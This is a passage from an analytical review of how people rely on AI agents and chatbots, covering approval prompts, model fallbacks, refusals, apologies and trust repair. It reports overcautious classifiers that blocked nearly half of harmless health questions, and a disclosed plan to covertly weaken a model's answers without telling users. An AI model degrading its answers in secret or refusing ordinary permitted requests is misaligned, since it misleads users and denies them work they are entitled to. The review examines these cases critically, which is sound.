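People with more information approved far fewer unsafe actions and only slightly fewer safe ones. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to read them. In daily use, where nearly all requests are safe, they might skip the extra detail.

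Many current requests are closer to the top row. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request had not included enough information. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

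Better information takes longer to read. The 117 fallbacks in the earlier example would take about half an hour at 16 seconds each, and over an hour at 33 seconds each. With the stricter threshold, the operator could review all 34 fallbacks in 19 minutes at 33 seconds each, though the system would miss three more of the cases that needed a person. Fewer fallbacks might therefore make it realistic to explain each one properly.

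None of these experiments varied only the time available. The evidence that time matters comes mostly from Anthropic's testers, who rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and from user reports. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

Developers can reduce the number of permission requests by confining an agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84 per cent. If 2 of every 100 requests had been about dangerous actions and the sandbox removed only harmless ones, the dangerous share would rise from 2 to 12.5 per cent. According to the paper, this approach works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. A mistake in the setup could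 turn a request that the user might have refused into a silent failure.

Claude Code's automated check involves the user only in certain situations. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval. Users might take these requests more seriously than routine ones because they follow signs of trouble. Anthropic's test does not settle this, because its dangerous command appeared among ordinary requests.

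There is some evidence that people engage more when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it proposes before starting work. A plan shows how the steps fit together, and rejecting it early can change the whole task. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have found a danger, so the higher rejection rate does not prove they supervise plans better.

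Refusing a single action may achieve much less. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a file with one command, the agent might try another command and ask again, and a user who expects this has little reason to keep refusing. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out the whole approach. They also advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may keep approving requests out of fatigue.

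## Shown and hidden fallbacks in language models

An approval request at least lets the user know that an agent has stopped, but a chatbot that falls back may refuse openly, pass the request to another model, or give a weaker answer without notice. In September 2025 and June 2026, users of ChatGPT and Claude protested about fallbacks they could not see. These disputes and the experiments on refusals are much better evidence of how people feel about fallbacks than of how they rely on a system afterwards.

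### From flag to fallback

Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of a risky request, alongside its most capable Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. Text that the user did not write can therefore trigger a fallback.

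If a classifier flags a request in one of Claude's apps, a less capable Opus model answers it. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. If users turn this switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who connect their own software to the model receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback themselves. A classifier can also cut off an answer that has already begun.

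A well-designed system makes the abstentions covered earlier when its answer is likely to be wrong, whereas the classifiers behind these fallbacks react to topics that someone could misuse. A flag is therefore not evidence that the stronger model would have made a mistake, and an answer without a flag is not more likely to be right.

A label still helps the user decide how far to rely on an answer. Suppose the stronger model is right 90 per cent of the time and the fallback 70 per cent. With labels, the user knows which figure applies. Without them, the user has to judge every answer by the average:

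| Share of the user's requests that trigger a hidden fallback | Expected accuracy of any answer | Chance that a wrong answer came from the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 89.99% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 84% | 56% |

A hidden fallback makes almost no difference to the first user. The second user cannot tell which answers need checking, so they should trust every answer a little less. They are likely to rely too much on the weakened answers and too little on the others.

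### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that the launch announcement listed three kinds of request that would openly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). The system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards, described a fourth kind.

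The fourth safeguard covered requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the computing systems that train them. According to the original paragraph, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Instead, Anthropic would make Fable's own answers less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it.

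Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1 per cent of all requests, the safeguard would have weakened up to 30 per cent of their answers, as in the second row of the table. If they sent 1 per cent of all requests, it would have weakened up to 3 per cent. The safeguard could therefore have had a large effect on a few users while having a negligible effect on most.

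According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic restricted these requests because it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards.

AI researchers and developers began to object within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

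Howard objected to the restriction itself, so making it visible would not satisfy him. Willison likewise wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict such requests but made a serious mistake by hiding the restriction.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that, starting that week, flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology.

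The original safeguard could give users a deliberately weakened answer, as Goldman wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* both wrongly described a quiet switch to a lesser model. The original paragraph ruled out a switch, and according to the revised system card, the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Anthropic introduced the switch to Opus only when it reversed the policy.

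The critics were responding to a policy they had read about. None of the critics Goldman quotes described receiving a weakened answer, so the dispute provides no evidence about how people rely on such answers.

### Hidden and narrow, or visible and broad

In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, explained why the company had first chosen a hidden safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be harder to evade and takes longer to build. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests with very few false alarms, so Anthropic could release the model sooner. The company warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

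How serious this drawback is depends on how much time each mistake wastes. Suppose that, among 100,000 harmless requests, a hidden safeguard wrongly flags 5 and a visible one wrongly flags 100. If a user needs two minutes to read the fallback notice and get the answer elsewhere, the visible safeguard wastes 200 minutes in total. An unlabelled weak answer might send a programmer looking for a bug for four hours, and five such answers would waste 1,200 minutes. The hidden safeguard would waste less time overall only if each weak answer wasted less than 40 minutes.

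This example leaves out the safeguard's effect on misuse, which is the reason the safeguard exists, and the risk that people learn to ignore frequent notices.

Visible fallbacks also matter to people who compare models. Under the original policy, a researcher who tested Fable on a restricted task could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best Fable could produce. One person who replied to the ClaudeDevs announcement welcomed being able to sort results by the model that produced them. Another wrote, "If I wanted an answer from Opus, I'd ask OPUS," and was annoyed at having to stop the automatic answer, select Fable again and retry.

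### OpenAI's routing of sensitive chats

OpenAI had faced similar complaints about ChatGPT nine months earlier. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the company had begun testing a "safety routing system". When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could send a message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. The system switched models for individual messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

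TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn off the routing and were unsure when a switch had happened. Many were paying for a particular model. Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". According to The Decoder, OpenAI first presented the routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", and Turley's statement extended it to a much wider range of conversations.

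| | What answered a flagged request | How the user could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, original safeguard for AI development | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | No notice |
| Fable 5, after the reversal | Opus 4.8 | Notice and label |
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | A reasoning model or a more careful GPT-5 | By asking |

Telling users about a fallback only when they ask is a weak form of disclosure, because they have to suspect a switch before they ask about it. A user who never suspects one learns no more than if the fallback were hidden.

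ChatGPT users also had less reason to discount the new model's answers. OpenAI chose it to handle distress better, so it may have been the better model for that conversation even if the user preferred the original model's style. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. A label would have helped both groups, but it would not have settled whether the routing was too cautious.

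OpenAI then improved the default model as well. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October cut the model's undesirable responses in conversations about distress by 65 to 80 per cent. A company needs to switch models less often when its default model handles such conversations better.

### Fallbacks on health questions

Visible fallbacks can be very common on harmless topics. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (*JMIR AI*, 2026), Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues entered 500 health questions into Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June. They took the first 500 in alphabetical order from HealthSearchQA, a collection of 3,173 questions that people commonly type into search engines. They entered each question in a new chat, and two reviewers recorded whether a fallback notice appeared before the answer.

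Fable fell back on 243 of the 500 questions, or 48.6 per cent. It answered 236 in full, and a safety interruption cut off its answers to the other 21. Adiniaev and colleagues worry more about the interrupted answers, because a reader may see a medical claim without the qualification that would have followed.

The rate varied widely by subject and type of question:

| Questions | Fell back |
|---|---|
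| Cancer | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| Prognosis or severity, any subject | 101 of 160 (63%) |
| Diagnosis or treatment, any subject | 1 of 55 (2%) |

"Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" triggered a fallback, while the same question about high blood pressure did not. The classifiers may have reacted to biomedical vocabulary, but questions with different wording also differed in medical content, so the study cannot separate the effects of wording and medical content.

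Questions that begin with the same words tend to be of the same type, so alphabetical order is not random. When Adiniaev and colleagues adjusted for the mix of subjects or question types in the full collection, the rate stayed between 47.5 and 48.8 per cent. Anthropic had stated that fallbacks affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's figure covers every use of the model.

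Very few people who ask such questions are planning harm, so nearly all of these fallbacks were probably unnecessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The study involved no users and did not record Opus 4.8's answers. It therefore measured how often the system fell back, but not whether people received worse information or relied on the system differently.

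### Changes since the study

The study describes a version of Fable 5 that was available for only four days. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls on it, and restored it on 1 July. The restored version had an extra cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's return and fallout* reports user complaints that coding had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions.

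On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the launch version had blocked almost all biology queries. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. The same reduction in the study's sample would leave about 36 fallbacks in 500 questions, or 7 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because Anthropic measured the reduction across its products, not on these questions.

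Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has also extended labelled fallbacks to other models. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it promises that all fallbacks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 will be visible, though the classifiers block some requests outright.

After a fallback, Claude stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, which could matter a great deal for reliance. If each message in a ten-message conversation has a 5 per cent chance of triggering a fallback and the user never switches back, the weaker model will write 24 per cent of the answers on average. The share would be lower if flagged messages cluster in a few conversations, as they probably do. Even so, a user who overlooks one notice could misjudge several later answers.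 OpenAI's routing avoided this problem by switching for one message at a time.

### How people respond to refusals

Experiments have examined refusals more closely than switches between models. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, found that people considered brief refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than refusals that gave more information or redirected the user. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that users preferred a full answer to an explained refusal, and an explained refusal to a bare one. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), users viewed a bare refusal more negatively than a response that gave safe general information and withheld only the harmful details.

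*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the number of refusals matters. In the study, 599 US adults recruited online saw an AI's responses to 18 general questions. Depending on the group, the AI refused none, two or four of the questions. Half of the answers it gave were right and half were wrong. Some participants saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also saw a reason, such as conflicting information.

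Participants were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, their satisfaction with the refusals averaged:

| | Two refusals in 18 | Four refusals in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Reason given | 1.91 | 1.41 |

A reason clearly helped when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

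The preference for wrong answers over refusals is less alarming because participants had not chosen the questions and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. They also rated their satisfaction "with the AI's answer", and a refusal contains no answer. But Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on such ratings could teach them to guess when they should refuse.

Refusals did not change how accurate participants thought the other answers were. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people do not automatically take refusals as a sign that the AI is selective about what it answers. In this experiment, participants were correct not to trust the remaining answers more, because the AI was right on half the questions it answered in every group (9 of 18 with no refusals, 8 of 16 with two and 7 of 14 with four). The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would notice when refusals do remove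 mostly wrong answers.

Refusals also had no significant effect on participants' overall rating of the AI, which combined trust, competence, usefulness and willingness to use it again. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the AI that never refused about 0.4 points higher. The questions came in random order, and Nahar and colleagues did not analyse whether a refusal changed people's response to the next answer.

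### Annoyance and reliance

Almost none of this is evidence about reliance. The complaints about Claude and ChatGPT express annoyance, mostly from AI researchers, developers and paying subscribers who chose to speak up. Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction and other ratings, and Adiniaev and colleagues counted fallbacks. The closest evidence is one user's account of stopping Opus and retrying with Fable after each switch. That user rejected the fallback's answers without reading them, which would be under-reliance if the answers were good, but one complaint cannot show how common this is.

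Complaints are also a misleading way to compare visible and hidden fallbacks, because people cannot complain about a weakened answer if they never noticed it was weakened. A company that makes its fallbacks visible may therefore receive more complaints even if its users are making fewer mistakes.

An experiment could measure reliance directly by showing two groups the same right and wrong answers and labeling some of them, for one group only, as written by a weaker model. If that group rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, the labels would have improved its reliance. The researchers could then add ordinary answers from the stronger model to test whether seeing a fallback also changes how closely people check unlabeled answers.

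## Warnings, explanations and apologies

Besides labelling an answer with the model that wrote it, designers can warn people before a fallback or failure, have the system explain what is happening at the time, or have it apologise afterwards. Most experiments judge these measures by how well they protect or restore trust, which is different from appropriate reliance because people can regain trust in a system that has not improved.

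### Preparing drivers for a safe stop

Kraus's second experiment tested a warning given before a fallback. The 47 lay drivers, about 27 years old on average, played Angry Birds while the simulated car drove itself. Once a minute they heard a beep and had to look at the road and touch the wheel. Before the drive, about half learned that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors. They also heard in detail what the car would then do, and practised a safe stop. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. About half of each group experienced a safe stop in the main drive.

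Mean trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, developed as follows:

| Preparation | Main drive | Before | After the stop, or an ordinary manoeuvre | After the next manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and practice | Safe stop (12 drivers) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Reasons and practice | No stop (11) | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |
| Neither | Safe stop (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Neither | No stop (13) | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

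After the stop, trust fell by 0.47 points among unprepared drivers and by only 0.08 among prepared ones. Trust fell slightly more, by 0.12 points, among prepared drivers who had no stop, so the stop does not seem to have reduced prepared drivers' trust.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Kraus found a significant dip only in the unprepared group, but did not test whether the two groups' dips differed. The dip was 0.45 points for unprepared drivers and 0.12 for prepared ones, measured as the average of the ratings before and after the stop minus the rating in between. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, reconstructed from Kraus's test statistics, runs from about −0.1 to 0.8 points, so preparation may have prevented the whole dip or none of it.

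The prepared drivers received both an explanation and practice, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In Kraus's first experiment, the drivers had practised the stop without learning the reason for it and still lost 0.63 points. Practice alone is therefore probably not enough, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Drivers who had heard about the car's weakness did not trust it significantly less just before the main drive. Their trust averaged 5.19, compared with 5.33 among the other drivers. Kraus also cites a 2018 experiment in which Körber and colleagues found that what drivers heard beforehand about an automated car's trustworthiness affected how much they trusted it in use.

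Prepared drivers had some reason to keep their trust steady, because they learned little from an event they already expected. But this holds only if the event fits the explanation. If the car stops on a dull day with no white truck in sight, glare is an unlikely cause, and a prepared driver should become more wary. Someone who has learned to think of stops as harmless might not notice the difference, though Kraus did not test this.

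Kraus counted the preparation as a success because trust did not fall. The Berlin researchers who exposed students to failures in training counted it as a success when the students checked more. A good warning could achieve both, keeping drivers calm about safe stops and making them watch more closely beside white trucks. It would have to be specific, like Kraus's, because general warnings did too little for the Berlin students and made Peters and Scharlau's participants perform worse.

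### Robots that acknowledge a failure

A system can also report a failure as soon as it happens. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people each solve six Tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. A Tangram puzzle involves filling an outline with seven flat pieces, and the robot placed four while the participant placed three. The participants were mostly students and university staff, and none had worked with robots before.

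The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where another piece belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding something. It reacted differently in each of the three puzzles:

| Reaction | What the robot said | Who put the error right |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The participant, if they noticed |
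| Partial acknowledgement | Something might have gone wrong, with an apology and a request to fix it if necessary | The participant |
| Full acknowledgement | What had gone wrong, with an apology | The robot |

The first reaction makes the event a silent failure. The second is close to a fallback because the robot hands the correction to a person, but only after the error. When the robot froze, it resumed by itself, so a person had nothing to correct.

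Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no failures, and 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, participants trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged the error than if it said nothing. Full acknowledgement did not produce significantly more trust than partial acknowledgement, even though the robot then repaired the error itself.

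Participants' comments suggest a practical reason. When the robot said nothing, several did not know whether they were supposed to help. When it asked them to fix the error, they knew what to do, although one participant would have preferred the robot to notice and fix it itself. The signal clearly affected trust here, but its effect was unclear in Mishler's far more urgent driving task.

Acknowledging a freeze made no significant difference. Many participants had thought the pause was harmless, and one compared it to "processing time". Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that calling such a pause a failure may do harm, but their data do not establish that. If they are right, a car that has made a routine safe stop should explain it as a precaution, provided it was one, rather than apologise for a malfunction.

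The team also tested whether seeing three different failures is worse than seeing the same one three times. Eighteen people saw one kind of failure throughout, and 36 saw all three kinds. After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds rated the robot as less intelligent, but this difference was gone by the third. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups at any point, though with only 18 people in the smaller group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. One would expect varied failures to do more damage because they suggest several faults instead of one.

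It is reasonable to trust a robot more if it notices its own errors, because its partner then has less to check. But people may also stop checking for errors it misses. Every participant in this experiment also experienced a failure that the robot did not acknowledge, which may have kept them alert. Tabatabaei and colleagues recorded ratings, so their results cannot show whether acknowledgement made anyone less watchful.

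### Explanations after an error

*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025), a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, compared three ways of restoring trust after a wrong answer. The 68 participants saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Depending on their group, they saw confidence scores, read explanations of what the system could do, or had some control and could give feedback. After each answer, they rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model.

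Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered much more slowly than the reliability ratings. The three groups recovered at the same pace, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Because every participant received one of the three measures, the experiment cannot show whether all of them helped or none did.

The model's record roughly justified a slow recovery in trust, although Martell and colleagues warn that an early error may damage trust irrevocably. By the third question, the model had answered two out of three correctly, or 67 per cent. If the remaining answers were all right, the share would rise to 80 per cent after five questions, 90 per cent after ten and 95 per cent after twenty. This curve also climbs quickly and then flattens, and it never returns to 100 per cent. The reliability of a single answer doesn't include past errors, so ratings of it could recover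 as soon as the answers were right again. Participants who said they still distrusted the model at the end may have been remembering the error correctly.

An experiment on financial advice appears to show that explanations do help. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) gave 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds three rounds of hypothetical advice from a human or an AI adviser. For about two thirds of participants, the fund recommended in the second round lost money. Half of this group then read an explanation that mentioned causes such as a decline in biotech shares and stressed the importance of spreading risk.

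| | Trust in round 1 (1 to 7) | Trust in round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error (100 people) | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Error with an explanation (97) | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| Error without an explanation (97) | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

Han and Ko report that people who received an explanation regained significantly more trust between the second and third rounds. But the two groups that experienced the error finished only 0.02 points apart. Over the whole experiment, the explanation's estimated effect on trust was about 0.07 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.31.

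Since both groups also started at nearly the same level, the significant result must come largely from the second round, when the group with explanations had lower trust. According to Han and Ko, participants gave their second-round ratings before they read the explanation, so this group may simply have had more trust to regain. In both groups, one round of good advice restored trust to at least its starting level.

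Participants with more financial knowledge lost more trust after the error and regained more later. Trust in AI advisers did not fall significantly more than trust in human advisers, which is some evidence against the idea that people are especially unforgiving of algorithms. Han and Ko measured reliance only by asking people whether they intended to keep using the adviser.

A loss also does not necessarily mean that the advice was bad, because a sensible investment can lose money. An explanation can correct the outcome bias that Yang and colleagues found if the fund fell for reasons no adviser could have foreseen, but the same explanation would be an excuse if the adviser had overlooked an obvious risk.

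### Apologies

Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, reviewed research from 2020 to 2023 and described three functions of an apology: comforting the person affected, affirming the standard that the offender broke, and conveying information about what went wrong. Only the information gives an operator a reason to rely on the system differently.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people recruited online to choose between apologies from a chatbot. Participants read conversations in which a user called Alice caught the chatbot in an error. In one of them, it had cited a research article that did not exist. The chatbot then replaced the reference and apologised in one of three ways:

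- A rote apology said only that it was sorry.
- An explanatory apology added that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time.
- An empathic apology acknowledged that a false reference can waste a researcher's time.

People generally preferred apologies that explained the error. But they favoured empathic apologies when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman because of her gender, and they had no clear preference when it had invented an article.

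After the invented article, the explanatory apology is the most useful of the three for guiding reliance, because it warns Alice that the next reference may be invented too. The empathic one may soothe her without telling her to check. Participants said they were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after a mistake about a booking time than after the invented article or the biased suggestion. But they were judging someone else's conversation, in which the chatbot always corrected the error, and the experiment did not measure whether they would follow later advice.

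In experiments with robots, the effect of an apology often fades. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested apologies in construction-style tasks. The apologies repaired trust better after the robot failed to make a delivery than after it gave wrong information. Participants aged 18 to 24 reacted strongly to both failure and apology but soon lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it.

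*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which apologies, explanations and promises all lost their power to restore trust as a robot's failures accumulated. Trust also drops more sharply if the robot promises to do better and then fails again. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that had visibly improved ended up with more trust than it had at the start, which nothing a robot said achieved after repeated failures.

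Experiments conflict on whether a system should accept blame. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation task in which trust recovered best when the robot blamed external circumstances. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes other tasks in which an apology that accepted fault worked better than a denial. These results may be compatible, since denying fault is not the same as blaming an outside cause. But neither comparison accounts for whether the robot's explanation was true. A robot that blames a slippery floor for a fault in its gripper might regain a partner's trust and then drop another piece.

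### When repaired trust is warranted

Suppose a person who is right 80 per cent of the time has stopped following a system after one bad error, and an apology persuades them to follow it again. The apology raises their accuracy by 10 percentage points if the system is right 90 per cent of the time, but lowers it by 10 points if the system is right only 70 per cent of the time. A trust questionnaire would show a successful repair in both cases, so it can't show whether the apology improved the person's accuracy.

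In the Beta benchmark, an apology that contains no new information does not change the operator's estimate. The newcomer whose estimate fell after one failure should keep the lower figure until the system has handled more cases well.

A true explanation can justify a faster recovery if it tells people where the system fails. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and all ten errors occur in the 20 cases with strong glare. Without an explanation, a person who is right 80 per cent of the time does best by following the system everywhere, and gets 90 cases right. With the explanation, they can follow it in the 80 clear cases and decide the other 20 themselves, which gives

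80 + 0.8 × 20 = 96 right answers

The system is still right 90 per cent of the time overall, and the person's general trust in it need not change. They get better at choosing when to rely on it.

Recovery is also justified if the system changes after a failure. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* proposes that a robot that has made repeated errors should automatically check its work, ask a person to confirm its actions or switch to a safer fallback. People became less willing to give the robot more tasks after as few as two errors. A fallback could repair trust by making another error less likely, though the experiment did not test this.

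### Advice that adapts to the user's trust

A system can try to raise a user's trust when it is unusually low and reduce it when it is unusually high. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people who answered science questions and with medical doctors who diagnosed fictional patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI failed by giving wrong advice, and it never abstained.

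Trust and reliance were much more closely linked here than in several experiments covered earlier. When trust was high, doctors who had disagreed with the AI accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. The link may have been closer partly because participants learned the right answer every time and rated their trust just before the next problem.

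The interventions followed a simple rule:

- If the last trust rating was below 5, the AI added three or four sentences in support of its answer.
- If the rating was above 8, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong.
- Otherwise, it gave only its answer and confidence.

The additional text was meant to make people think about the advice instead of accepting or dismissing it out of habit. When a supporting explanation appeared, participants also had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice.

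Srinivasan and Thomason measured inappropriate reliance by adding the rate of over-reliance to the rate of under-reliance. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced this sum by 9 to 38 per cent, depending on the task and on how well calibrated the AI's confidence was. Giving reasons for doubt when trust was high reduced it by 19 to 36 per cent. Decisions became more accurate in both cases. The improvements were generally smaller across all the problems on which people and the AI disagreed, because most people's trust was sometimes in the middle range, where the AI behaved as usual.

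Showing supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors' decisions less accurate, perhaps because the explanations made wrong advice sound convincing too. Reasons to doubt the advice helped less when they were shown constantly than when they were shown occasionally. People may have stopped reading them carefully, as they do with frequent permission requests.

These experiments used a simulated AI, so Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test with a real but small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 60 lay participants. The results for problems on which the person and the AI at first disagreed were:

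| | Same advice for everyone | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The model answered each question ten times and recommended its most common answer. To express doubt, it showed the reasoning behind an attempt that had reached the other answer. People therefore saw reasons for doubt only when the ten answers disagreed, which is when they were most likely to need them.

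When trust was high, a ten-second pause after the AI's answer, with no explanation, also made people less likely to follow wrong advice. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" had no clear benefit. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no extra work during the wait. If it had worked, people would have relied on the AI more without having a better reason to.

The comparisons at low and high trust have a weakness. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to groups at random, but the interventions could change their later trust ratings, so those who reported low trust in one group may have differed from those who reported it in another. The groups were also small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors each.

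High trust is sometimes justified. The well-calibrated simulated AI was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for lay people on their own and 74 per cent for doctors. Because these accuracy rates were close, people had good reason to weigh each answer. If an AI were right 99 per cent of the time, giving people reasons for doubt might mainly cause them to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems should respond to the gap between trust and reliability, not to trust alone.

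The method would also be hard to use outside the laboratory, where people rarely learn the right answer at once and do not rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from the record of right and wrong answers. In new sessions, the best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own ratings, and none of the five reliably detected moments of low or high trust. A system would probably have to ask people how much they trust it, and frequent questions could become as tiresome as frequent requests for approval.

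Srinivasan and Thomason warn that developers could use knowledge of a person's trust to manipulate them, and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust. A company that wanted people to use its product more could easily adopt only half the method, reassuring users who doubt the AI but doing nothing about those who trust it too much.
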